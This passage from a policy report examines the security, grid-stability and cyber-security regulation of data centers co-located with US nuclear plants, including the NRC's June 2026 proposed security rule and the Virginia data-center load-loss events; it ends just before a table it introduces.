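One event could therefore deprive the data center of its reactor, its staff and its fuel deliveries. A grid connection would replace only the reactor's power. To keep its service running, the company would need to be able to move the work to a distant site, which is easier for some uses than for others. Accidents this serious are rare. Only one at a US commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has led officials to advise nearby residents to leave. But a developer that chooses a nuclear site for its reliability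 should plan for this possibility.

A security alert could restrict movement even if no radiation escaped. Under 10 CFR 73.55, a plant must let authorized emergency personnel reach the affected areas quickly, but that requirement does not give a data center's repair crew a right to cross the plant's property. If the crew might need to reach a substation during an alert, the companies should put the substation where the crew can reach it without entering the plant.

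Nuclear workers may have to stay on site when others leave. In June 2026, the NRC proposed security changes that include special work-hour rules for a "sequestration event", in which staff stay at a plant because of dangerous conditions outside. A plant owner could use these rules for up to 60 days without asking for an exemption. The rules are based on arrangements that the NRC approved during the COVID-19 pandemic. No comparable federal rule covers data centers, so a data center's owner decides whether to keep people on site, subject to official evacuation orders.

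### Checking safety against security

Measures that improve security can make a plant less safe, and measures that improve safety can weaken security. A new barrier might slow down a fire engine, and building work might close a road that guards use. The NRC added 10 CFR 73.58 in 2009 to make owners look for such conflicts and manage them, partly in response to a petition asking for rules on plant changes that could weaken protection against sabotage.

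Section 73.58 would apply when the owner altered the plant to accommodate a data center, for example by moving a fence or building a substation. It less clearly applies when Amazon puts up another building on its own land, since that is not a change to the plant. But 73.55 requires the owner to analyze site-specific conditions that affect security, and a large new data center next door is surely one of them. An owner that considered only its own construction would miss much of the data center's effect on security.

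The owner makes many of these judgments itself, as it does in a 50.59 evaluation. Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.54(p), it may change its security plan without the NRC's prior approval if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. NRC inspectors can examine the decision, but neighbors can't because the plan is confidential. The secrecy is justified because a published plan would help an attacker, but it leaves the public relying on NRC inspections even more for security than for safety.

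An owner could still say publicly, without giving an attacker anything useful, that it had assessed the data center's effect on security and that the NRC had inspected the result. No such statement about Susquehanna is known.

### The June 2026 proposal

On June 23, 2026, the NRC announced a proposed rule called "Modernizing Security Requirements". Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the 253-page proposal an "omnibus" overhaul because it covers subjects ranging from drug tests to classified documents. The rule would change many of the requirements that matter where a data center adjoins a nuclear plant, although it is not about data centers.

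The main idea is to replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones. A prescriptive rule specifies what the owner must do, such as how brightly to light an area. A performance-based rule specifies the required result, such as detecting an intruder at any time, and lets the owner choose the method. The current rules already include both kinds. The table shows some of the changes the NRC (2026) proposed.

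| Subject | Rule in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the security program | Prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | Prevent a release that would expose people outside to more than a set radiation dose |
| Clear strip beside the protected area's barrier | Normally required outdoors | Optional if the owner can detect intruders another way |
| Armed responders | At least ten | A number the owner can justify, with the option of relying on police or other outside responders |
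| Each guard's participation in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Credit checks on workers with unescorted access | At the start and again later | At the start only |
| Audits of contractors' vetting programs | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Start of the full vetting program at a new plant | Before fuel arrives | Before workers first load fuel into the reactor |
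| Conflicts between safety and security | A separate rule, 73.58 | A short requirement in 73.55 |

Existing plants that complied with 73.55 when the new rule took effect would also comply with the new version without changing anything. They could choose to adopt the more flexible terms, and the NRC would check the results by inspection.

Several of these changes could reduce the separation between a plant and a data center. Without the requirement for a clear strip, a neighbor's building could in principle stand closer to the protected area. The replacement for 73.58 would keep the basic duty to manage conflicts but move the detail into guidance, which owners don't have to follow. A careful owner could still be just as thorough, but an inspector would have less specific text to cite when an owner had been careless.

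The vetting changes matter most at a new site where crews are building a reactor and a data center together. Fresh fuel could arrive before the full vetting program began. The NRC argues that fuel is no riskier in storage at the plant than in transit, and that the risk begins to rise only when workers load it into the reactor. Separate rules would continue to protect the stored fuel. The agency had already allowed this timing at Vogtle's two newest reactors under a 2021 exemption. Owners could also escort some reactor construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug and alcohol testing program.

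### The NRC's reasons

In the NRC's (2026) announcement, Chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The lighting rule is a good example, because modern sensors can detect a person in the dark better than a guard can under dim lamps. The agency also noted that today's plants were designed with little thought for security, so their owners added barriers and guards later. Designers of new reactors can make sabotage harder from the start.

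The NRC would extend that principle considerably. Owners now identify "target sets", which are groups of equipment or actions that must all fail for an attack to cause serious damage. Under the proposal, if an owner showed that the attackers in the design basis threat could not cause a release above the dose limits, even if guards and operators did nothing, most of 73.55 would no longer apply to that reactor. Rules on computer security and worker vetting could still apply. If such a reactor supplied an AI campus, the data center might be more heavily guarded than the reactor.

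Cost was another reason. The NRC estimated that the changes would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounted later savings. Nearly all of that would go to the industry. The savings would be roughly $45 million to $52 million a year, or about half a million dollars for each operating US reactor if existing plants received all of it. That is little compared with the cost of a full guard force, so the NRC does not appear to expect many owners to dismiss their guards.

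### Objections and support

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, criticized the proposal the day the NRC announced it. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, said the "clear objective" was to save reactor owners money. He also objected that the NRC had recently eliminated the security and incident-response office it set up after the September 11 attacks.

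Lyman's first specific objection was that the new aim would accept attacks that caused severe damage and released more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident. The comparison is fair, because the new aim would rely on dose limits such as the 25 rem used for the exclusion area, while the NRC estimates that the most exposed person near Three Mile Island received less than 0.1 rem. About half of that reactor's core melted, but its containment building held in most of the radioactive material. A security program that let attackers cause similar damage would fail under the current rule but might pass under the proposed aim.

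The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new aim by continuing to prevent core damage. Owners are likely to do this, but the proposal would also let them voluntarily adopt the new aim and redo their analysis. The change raises some concern for workers at a data center just outside the exclusion area, because they would be among the people closest to any release.

Lyman also objected that an owner could replace its armed responders with local police, who have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to stop a modern terrorist attack. Under the proposal, an owner would need the NRC commissioners' approval before relying solely on outside responders, an important safeguard that UCS's statement leaves out. Relying on them partly would not require this approval. A data center strengthens Lyman's point about other duties, since the same police would probably have to protect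 both sites in an emergency.

The proposal would loosen many rules but tighten some. UCS did praise one part, which would require better protection against theft for high-assay low-enriched uranium, the more highly enriched fuel that many small reactor designs need.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes advanced reactors, supported the flexible approach. According to McGuire's summary, the alliance said the proposal would address security responsibly without unnecessarily limiting the technology's use, and recommended one change to accommodate more types of reactor. The alliance has a good case for new designs, because a fixed minimum of ten responders makes little sense for a very small reactor that could not release much radiation. The case is weaker for large plants already running, where the fixed requirements do little to hold back new technology and give inspectors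 a clear minimum to enforce.

### Still a proposal

The rule was not final in early December 2026. The comment period closed on July 27, about a month after publication, compared with five months for the 2006 proposal. As of September 1, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). That would miss the November deadline in President Trump's order. Nieh had conceded that some rules would be late because the agency needed time to process comments and complete a White House review, according to Power Magazine. He denied that the agency was rushing and said much of the technical work had been under way for more than a decade.

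Until a final rule takes effect, 73.55, 73.56 and 73.58 apply as they stand. The NRC could still change the proposed text in response to comments, so an owner planning a data-center connection now should meet the current requirements and not count on the looser ones.

### Whether the plant's guards make the data center safer

A developer might see a nuclear plant's armed guards as an advantage of the site. They probably deter some trespassers and thieves, and the local police are likely to know the area well. If the data center were inside the owner-controlled area, the plant's outer checks might also stop some people before they reached it.

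The benefit is smaller for a data center that only adjoins the plant. The plant's guards are there to protect the reactor, and they may have to stay at their posts while someone breaks into a server building. Under 10 CFR 73.55, the person directing the plant's security force cannot have other duties that interfere with that role. A data center therefore needs its own guards. The plant's guards also can't stop a thief who copies files over a network.

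The data center would also add to the guards' work. More workers, vehicles and visitors near the boundary would lead to more mistakes and false alarms, and guards have to take each one seriously until they know it is harmless. No published study appears to have measured this extra work. It is probably modest for a finished campus with its own road and a wide buffer, and much greater during construction or where the two sites share an entrance.

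The burden matters more, because the data center can hire its own guards, while the plant's guards have a duty to the public that they can't set aside for a neighbor. If the plant needs more guards because of the data center, the plant's owner should hire them and charge the data center. The proposed rule would make it easier for an owner to avoid that expense, because the owner would decide how many armed responders it needed.

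## When data-center load disappears: the Virginia disturbance of July 2024

Even if fences and guards keep a data center's workers away from a nuclear plant, a behind-the-meter connection links the two sites electrically. If the data center suddenly stops drawing power, the plant's output has to go somewhere else almost at once. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center demand in Virginia dropped off the public grid without warning. The data centers were ordinary grid customers, and no account of the event mentions a nuclear plant. The event matters for co-location because the data centers' own equipment disconnected them while the grid's protection was working correctly, and a data center beside a reactor would probably have similar equipment.

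### Six faults in 82 seconds

The disturbance began at about 7 p.m., according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025. A lightning arrester, which diverts lightning surges to the ground, failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds.

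Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so breakers usually reconnect a line automatically in case the fault has cleared. The breakers at each end of this line were set to try three times. Both ends made their first attempt at the same time and their next two at different times. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt caused another short circuit, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

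| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: arrester fails | 0 | 42 |
| 2: first attempt, both ends | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3: second attempt, one end | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4: second attempt, other end | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5: third attempt, one end | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6: third attempt, other end | 81.7 | 59 |

The breakers cleared all six faults properly. The data centers switched themselves to backup power; utility equipment did not disconnect any of the 1,500 MW. About 1,260 MW of the demand dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours. The loss was spread over roughly 25 to 30 substations, according to Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*.

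When demand falls suddenly, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. In this case it rose from the normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 107% of normal because the lines were carrying less power. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which support it when lines are heavily loaded.

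NERC judged that neither change threatened the grid. It was more concerned about what a larger loss could do, since planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant but not for the loss of this much demand.

### Why the data centers disconnected

Even a brief power interruption can make servers fail, so data centers have uninterruptible power supplies. When the voltage dips, their batteries take over within milliseconds. Most of these systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, so a single short dip should reduce demand only briefly.

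NERC learned from the data centers' owners why so much demand stayed off the grid. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and their staff usually have to switch back to the grid by hand. Others have controls that count voltage dips, an approach NERC (2025) later described as "3 strikes you're out". After a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, these controls move the data center to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it. The third dip in Virginia came 16 seconds after the first, so it would have triggered this typical setting, although the three dips together lasted less than a fifth of a second.

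Counting dips makes sense for one building, because repeated dips can be a sign of a longer outage, and a few hours on backup power cost much less than losing the servers. But the designers of these controls had not coordinated them with the utilities' practice of reconnecting lines. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that this lack of coordination was the real failure. Data-center companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices responded the same way.

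Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, gave a simpler explanation, which is that data centers are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. The July 2024 event fits Savalia's account better, because most of the lasting loss came at the third dip. A larger event two years later gives more support to Bernabeu's explanation.

### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

On February 17, 2025, about 1,500 MW of demand again dropped off the grid in the part of PJM served by the utility Dominion Energy, the site of the 2024 event. A much larger loss followed in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. PJM and Dominion published preliminary findings the next month.

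At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure put a 230,000-volt line out of service. The grid's protection again cleared the fault normally, but data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which made data centers using another 1,099 MW disconnect. PJM's total demand fell nearly 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators told power plants to reduce their output and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes NERC allows.

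It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, but PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is more worrying, because the first group of data centers created the disturbance that disconnected the second. Most of the loss came as soon as the line failed, so removing the three-dip counters would probably not have prevented it.

Texas has had smaller losses more often. Mughees and colleagues list 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which demand at cryptocurrency mines fell by more than 100 MW, about one every five or six weeks. The drops ranged from 17% to 95% of the mines' demand. The mines don't train AI models, but they use power electronics similar to those in AI data centers. No known account of these events reports that a nuclear plant tripped.

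### A 1,200 MW reactor loses its data center

Suppose a 1,200 MW unit supplies a 480 MW data center behind the meter and sends the remaining 720 MW to the grid. If the data center switches to batteries, its 480 MW flows out through the plant's switchyard instead, and the grid receives the full 1,200 MW. The generator's output hardly changes, so the reactor can keep running. With a 960 MW data center, the flow to the grid would jump from 240 to 1,200 MW.

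A large grid can absorb either surplus. If frequency rose in the same proportion as in July 2024, losing 480 MW of load would raise it by about 0.015 hertz and losing 960 MW by about 0.03 hertz. The effects near the plant could be more serious. An existing plant's lines were built to carry its full output, but the grid operator may since have allocated some of that capacity to other power plants.

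The timing also matters, because the fault that disconnects the data center disturbs the generator too. While the voltage is low, the generator can't send out all its power, so the turbine speeds up. Customers still connected when the voltage recovers help slow it down. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, warn that losing a large customer at that moment makes the generator's swings worse, especially if the two are electrically close. A behind-the-meter data center is about as close as a large customer can be. If the generator falls out of step with the grid, protective equipment disconnects it.

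If the plant and its customers were on an isolated system, there would be no wider grid to absorb the surplus power. Losing the smaller data center would cut the unit's load by 40%, and losing the larger one would cut it by 80%, assuming the other customers kept using the same amount. The plant's controls would partly close the turbine's steam valves, send the extra steam around the turbine to the condenser and lower the reactor's power. If the loss were more than these systems could handle, the plant would trip.

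With the 50% limit in the Westinghouse document that EPRI cites, the plant should trip on the 80% loss but not on the 40% loss. A newer design that met EPRI's own requirements should not trip on either. An owner would need to use the figure from its plant's safety analysis.

EPRI also says that co-location with a large data center could sometimes prevent a trip when the plant loses its grid connection, because the data center would still draw power from the generator. The table shows how much load the 1,200 MW unit would lose in each case and applies the 50% limit.

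| What disconnects | With a 480 MW data center | With a 960 MW data center |
|---|---|---|
| The data center, and the grid takes the surplus | No lasting loss of load | No lasting loss of load |
| The data center, with no wider grid | 40%: no trip | 80%: trip |
| The grid, and the data center keeps running | 60%: trip | 20%: no trip |
| Both | 100%: trip | 100%: trip |

A bigger data center therefore makes the plant more vulnerable to losing the data center but less vulnerable to losing the grid. That second benefit depends on the data center staying connected during a severe grid disturbance, which is when the Virginia data centers disconnected. The reactor would also have to keep voltage and frequency steady for a single customer. An owner shouldn't count on this benefit without testing the data center's response.

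Dividing the load between units reduces the risk. If Talen had split Amazon's planned 960 MW at Susquehanna evenly, each unit's share would have been 38% of its capacity. Both units would still have lost load at once if the whole campus had disconnected. Even if the plant survived each loss, frequent losses would count toward the number its designers allowed for.

### Swings in AI demand

A data center can also disturb a generator while it stays connected. During AI training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. They use much more power while they calculate. Shamseldein and colleagues report that the resulting swings in demand range from tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW, and can repeat from less than once to tens of times a second.

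Longer pauses, such as those to save a copy of the model, can cause bigger drops. Mughees and colleagues say that a training site's demand can fall from near its maximum to 20–25% of that maximum within seconds, then recover just as quickly. If a 480 MW data center fell to 25%, its demand would drop by 360 MW, or 30% of the reactor's output in the example. A campus running several jobs would probably have smaller swings, because the jobs would not all pause together. Demand from people using finished models is less regular from moment to moment, but it follows a daily and weekly pattern.

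The speed of the swings matters as much as their size. Groups of generators have natural frequencies, and small swings that repeat at one of those frequencies can build into a large oscillation. According to Shamseldein and colleagues, swings slower than about 1 hertz can make generators in distant regions oscillate against each other. Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, they can affect units at the same power plant. From about 5 hertz upward, they can twist the shaft connecting a turbine to its generator, which can eventually crack it. Any large turbine faces these risks, whether its steam comes from a reactor or a coal boiler.

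Mughees and colleagues report that a 2025 investigation by Dominion found an oscillation in this last range, at about 14.7 hertz, on 115,000-volt lines serving data centers in Northern Virginia. It lasted for months during 2022 and 2023, and Dominion traced it to one campus. Either a data center's computing or the controls in its power supplies can cause such an oscillation, so it is not clear evidence of a problem with AI training. There is no known report that it damaged a generator, but it showed that one customer can disturb the surrounding grid for months.

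Mughees and colleagues also modeled a 1,000 MW data center to study how quickly oscillations fade after a small disturbance. When they weakened the simulated grid to a third of its original strength, the damping ratio, a measure of this fading, fell from 0.227 to 0.150, but the system remained stable. For a co-located data center, the local grid is likely to be weakest when the reactor is shut down, because a large generator helps hold the voltage steady. Engineers should therefore study the connection with the reactor off as well as on.

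### Storage and power smoothing

Batteries or capacitors inside a data center can supply power when its chips need more and recharge when the chips need less. This equipment doesn't have to store much energy, since a 360 MW swing that lasts ten seconds involves only 1 MWh, but it must charge and discharge very quickly. Mughees and colleagues note that storage is most useful if it is ready before the change begins. This is possible with AI training because the software determines when the chips will pause.

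Operators can also smooth the demand at its source. They can limit how fast the chips increase their power or keep them drawing a minimum amount while they wait, which wastes some electricity. They can also schedule training jobs so that they don't all pause at the same time.

None of this helps if the whole data center disconnects, because the open breaker then cuts its batteries off from the plant. A battery on the plant's side could take the surplus while the reactor reduced its power. If the 1,200 MW reactor could lower its output by 5% of full power, or 60 MW, each minute, it would need eight minutes to adjust to the loss of a 480 MW customer. The battery would have to accept 480 MW at the start and absorb 32 megawatt-hours in total, so it would be large and expensive. For a plant with a strong grid connection, it is probably better to keep the data center from disconnecting.

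### Ride-through rules in Texas and PJM

A ride-through rule requires a customer or generator to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. Grid operators had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, many of which used to disconnect during minor faults. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for these plants in 2019, and mandatory standards followed.

Texas was the first to put detailed ride-through rules for data centers into force. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, proposed them on November 14, 2025. The proposal covered large sites where computing accounts for at least half of the demand (NERC, 2026). The state's utility commission approved the rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026), and they took effect on August 1.

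*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out the final terms. During a voltage dip, a data center may reduce its demand by an amount that depends on how far the voltage falls. It must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers to 90% of normal. ERCOT will not fully enforce the requirement for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage until 2028.

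The rules exempt data centers that were operating by November 14, 2025, and some that had signed a connection agreement by then, including agreements with a co-located power plant. This spares owners from replacing equipment they had already bought, but it also exempts many of the sites most likely to have the old settings.

Egan and Choi proposed similar terms for PJM in September 2026. A data center would also have to keep its demand within 10% of its earlier level during specified changes in frequency. Under PJM (2026), some sites already built or under construction would have until November 2027 to comply, or until a year after they start operating if that is later. PJM could require an existing data center to comply within 90 days if it was contributing to a serious problem, such as a risk of voltage collapse. This is stricter than the Texas approach, and the July 2026 loss is a good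 reason for it.

FERC's case on large customers in PJM prompted this proposal. That case leaves out co-located customers, so the final rules need to make clear whether the same requirements apply behind a plant's meter.

Dominion's own rule for repeated voltage dips requires new large customers to be able to stay connected through at least six attempts to reconnect a line, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds. The July 2024 disturbance was very similar, and a data center that disconnected after three dips would violate the rule. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM, requires customers to ride through only two voltage disturbances in a row.

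Savalia acknowledged that riding through a disturbance lets it reach further into the building, and said that some existing equipment can't ride through. He wanted utilities to publish how their lines reconnect so that data-center engineers could choose suitable settings. Cooper (2026) is more optimistic in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. He wrote in November that the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to start operating, and argued that firm rules need not slow construction. Cooper runs ON.energy, an energy-storage company that could benefit from such rules, but the new sites will soon provide evidence for or against his argument.

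Shamseldein and colleagues wrote their July 2026 report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit organization of power-industry engineers. They recommend that large customers be able to do three things:

- stay connected during a disturbance whenever that is safe for the grid and for their own equipment
- adjust their demand quickly to limit the harm to the grid
- return in planned stages after the fault is over

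They accept that a short reduction in load during a severe voltage dip can help the grid, so they put more weight on the load returning predictably. Hundreds of megawatts coming back at once could cause a second disturbance. Their recommendations to grid operators are not binding.

### NERC's alerts and standards

NERC also began with advice, issuing a Level 2 alert in September 2025 that recommended actions to the companies that plan and run the grid. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers and other computing loads. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted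 for Comments* (2026).

The alert listed seven "essential actions". Grid companies should collect data on how each data center's protection works, study what would happen if many data centers disconnected at once, and install instruments that record how the centers behave during faults. They should also test new data centers with the computers running, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the advice.

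The alert explicitly covers data centers co-located with power plants. It advises grid companies to apply their connection requirements even if the data center connects through the plant's equipment. It also advises them to warn the owners of nearby power plants before testing a data center. The warning would give reactor operators time to prepare or ask for a different date.

On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest loss in Virginia, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to submit a first set of mandatory standards and until March 1, 2027 to submit a plan for further ones. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first set passed its final industry ballot in October. It would apply to computing loads of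 at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. The draft criteria NERC described in May started at 20 MW and 60,000 volts, so the new version leaves out many smaller sites, which can still matter if they are close together and respond to the same fault.

NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). FERC is not known to have decided on either. PJM said in August that NERC's first standards would not set minimum ride-through requirements, and that it expected those requirements in 2027. For now, a data center outside Texas may have to meet a utility's own terms, such as Dominion's, or none at all.

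Without waiting for these rules, a nuclear plant's owner can require ride-through tests and a staged return in its contract with the data center, and refuse to connect the site until it passes the tests. Until then, the owner should assume the worst case in its safety evaluation, as ERCOT has told its planners to do when they don't know a data center's settings. According to Savalia, the planners assume that the site disconnects if the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not come back during the simulation. Under that assumption, the first dip in July 2024 would have disconnected the site.

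## Cyber security: two sets of rules and a gap between them

The Virginia data centers dropped off the grid unintentionally, because of settings in their own equipment. An intruder who took control of a data center might be able to change its demand deliberately, so the operator of a connected nuclear plant has an interest in how well the data center's owner protects its computers. Federal cyber security rules apply to the plant and to the companies that run the grid, but no comparable rule applies to the data center.

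### What a nuclear plant has to protect

The main rule for nuclear plants is 10 CFR 73.54, eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR is the online edition of federal regulations). It requires a plant's owner to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are protected against cyber attacks, up to and including those in the design basis threat. The rule covers systems that serve four purposes:

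- safety, such as shutting down and cooling the reactor
- security, such as detecting intruders and controlling who enters
- emergency preparedness, including communications with people outside the plant
- support for any of these, if a compromise of the supporting equipment would harm them

The rule also defines harm broadly. The owner has to prevent attacks that would expose or alter data or software, block access to a system, or interfere with its operation. Copying a protected file could therefore count as harm, even if the equipment kept working.

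An owner starts by analyzing its digital systems and identifying the equipment that needs protection. It must evaluate any change to that equipment in advance and train its staff and contractors. It also needs a plan for detecting an attack, limiting the damage, correcting the weakness and restoring what was affected. The NRC approves this plan, which must account for "site-specific conditions". A data center that takes several hundred megawatts from the plant is surely one of those conditions. The detailed procedures stay at the plant, where NRC inspectors examine them from time to time. A plant must tell the NRC within one hour of discovering that a cyber attack has harmed a protected function, according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications*.

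The NRC first addressed cyber security in a February 2002 order to plant owners, which it replaced with much stronger requirements in 2009. It had planned to put these requirements in the physical security rule, 73.55. According to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, it instead made them a separate rule so that it could later extend them to other types of facility. It can't extend them to a commercial data center, because it has authority only over nuclear facilities and materials.

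The nuclear industry thinks the rule already covers too much. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), says that owners have identified thousands of digital devices at each reactor that need protection, and that most have no connection to radiological safety or security. NEI petitioned the NRC in June 2014 to narrow the rule, but the NRC (2021) refused.

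The institute has a point that work on harmless devices takes time away from important ones. But the broad rule is useful where a plant supplies a data center, because the new connection mostly affects relays, breakers and generator controls. These are some distance from the reactor, and a narrower rule could easily leave them out.

### Isolation and defense in layers

Nuclear plants isolate the digital equipment that is critical to safety and security from outside networks, including the internet, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*. In principle, an outside computer then has no connection for sending instructions to that equipment. Plants can share information such as their power output through devices that send data out but cannot receive any. For some functions, plants still use analog equipment, which has no software to alter.

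Isolation alone can't protect the equipment, because people still have to maintain, repair and replace it. The rule therefore requires defense in depth, so that safety does not depend on any single barrier. If one barrier fails, others should slow the intruder or reveal the intrusion, and staff should be able to keep the plant's important functions working while they respond. As with the physical zones around the reactor, controls are stricter for the equipment that matters most.

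A data center is poorly suited to this kind of isolation because it exists to exchange data with customers. Its owner can still isolate the systems that run the building's power and cooling, and has good commercial reasons to do so, but no NRC inspector will check whether the owner has done it.

### How the NRC and FERC divided the plant

A nuclear plant's turbine, generator and the equipment around them, which engineers call the balance of plant, are much the same as in a coal-fired plant. In the late 2000s, regulators disagreed about whose cyber security rules should cover this equipment.

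The alternative to the NRC's rule was NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory for the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid. The companies must identify the computer systems that could affect the grid, restrict access to them, vet the people who use them, report incidents and plan for recovery. FERC approves the standards, and NERC can penalize companies that break them.

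The first CIP standards exempted facilities regulated by the NRC. In March 2009 FERC pointed out that the NRC's rules didn't cover all the equipment in a nuclear plant, so some of it might fall under neither set of rules. To prevent that, FERC put the unregulated part of the balance of plant under the CIP standards. Each plant could then have two cyber security regulators, so FERC told NERC to find a "bright line" between them.

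The NRC's commissioners resolved most of the problem on October 21, 2010. They decided that 73.54 covers balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety", according to the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024). The NRC generally counts equipment whose compromise could cause an unplanned shutdown or a sudden change in the reactor's operation, such as turbine controls, which can trip the reactor. Six days earlier, NERC had told FERC that all of the balance of plant came under the NRC's rules, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Balance of Nuclear Plant Not Subject to CIP Standards* (2010). After the commissioners' decision, plant owners revised their cyber security plans to include this equipment.

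FERC and NERC kept authority over the rest of the grid. Owners' revised plans generally cover the electrical equipment the owners control, up to its first connection with the offsite grid. Beyond that point, the CIP standards cover the utility's important substations and the grid operator's control centers. The exemption in NERC's *Standard CIP-002-4*, an older version of the standard that identifies important systems, applies only to nuclear-plant equipment that the NRC regulates under a cyber security plan.

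This division works for a plant that sells all its power to the grid. A behind-the-meter line complicates it because the line branches off close to the boundary, and the rules that apply can depend on who owns the equipment. If the plant owns a new relay that could trip the reactor, 73.54 should cover it. If the transmission utility owns the relay, the CIP standards cover it when it is important enough to the grid. If the data center owns it, neither set of rules applies directly.

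The NRC has written an alternative rule, 10 CFR 73.110, for plants licensed under its newer rules. It requires "reasonable assurance" against cyber attacks that would release radiation above set dose limits or harm the plant's physical security. It does not list attacks that would only stop the plant from producing electricity. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes the same approach for plants licensed under the older rules. Those plants may get this choice too if the NRC completes the security changes it proposed in June 2026.

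Matching protection to consequences makes sense for a small reactor that could not release much radiation. But if an owner used the alternative to remove generating equipment from its NRC plan, FERC and NERC would have to decide whether the CIP standards covered that equipment, as they did in 2009.

### What binds the data center

CIP-002-4 lists the types of company it applies to, including transmission owners, generator owners, grid operators and "load-serving entities" (companies that supply electricity to customers). The list does not include customers, however large. A data center's owner might have to register with NERC if it also owned transmission lines or large generators synchronized with the grid, but only because of that equipment.

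NERC began to change this in 2026 for reasons unrelated to hacking. The law firm Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* reports that NERC's working group on large loads had found "multiple high-impact risks" that companies already registered with NERC could not adequately address. A utility can study a data center and install instruments at its own substation, but the data center's owner chooses the settings inside the building. The group recommended registering these customers and thought one 500 MW site might need different treatment from several 100 MW sites.

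The first draft, in April, proposed a single category, the computational load entity, for sites that had more than 1 MW of computing equipment and met the draft's size and voltage thresholds, according to Climate Solutions Law. On August 19 NERC raised those thresholds and replaced the category with two, computational load owner and computational load operator, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. The split matters because one company may own a data center while another runs it. Amazon's campus at Susquehanna would be far above the new 50 MW threshold.

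Registration alone would not put a data center under the CIP standards. NERC can enforce a standard only against the types of company that standard names, so it would have to add data centers to the CIP standards or write new ones for them. Ampyx Cyber lists three new standards in the August package, CLO-001 to CLO-003, and limited changes to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid, but none of these is a CIP standard. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order that set NERC's deadlines, does not mention cyber security.

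As of early December 2026, FERC had not yet decided on the first package, so no mandatory NERC standard applied to large loads. NERC had no known proposal to apply the CIP standards to them, though its plan for a second round could include cyber security.

It is reasonable for NERC to address accidental disconnections before cyber attacks, because data centers have repeatedly disconnected by accident, while no intruder is known to have made one disturb the grid. The new standards could also help security indirectly, since a grid company that knows how a data center's protection systems work can more easily notice unusual behavior. But a site can pass every ride-through test and still have controls that are poorly protected against intruders.

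For now, a data center's cyber security depends on its owner, its customers, its insurers and its contracts with the plant and the utility. The largest cloud-computing companies may be well protected even without a rule, because they employ many more security specialists than a nuclear plant does, but the plant's owner can't rely on a regulator to have checked their protection.

### What has to pass between the two sites

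The two companies need to exchange some information, even if their computer networks are entirely separate. The table lists the main kinds of information and the rules that apply to them.

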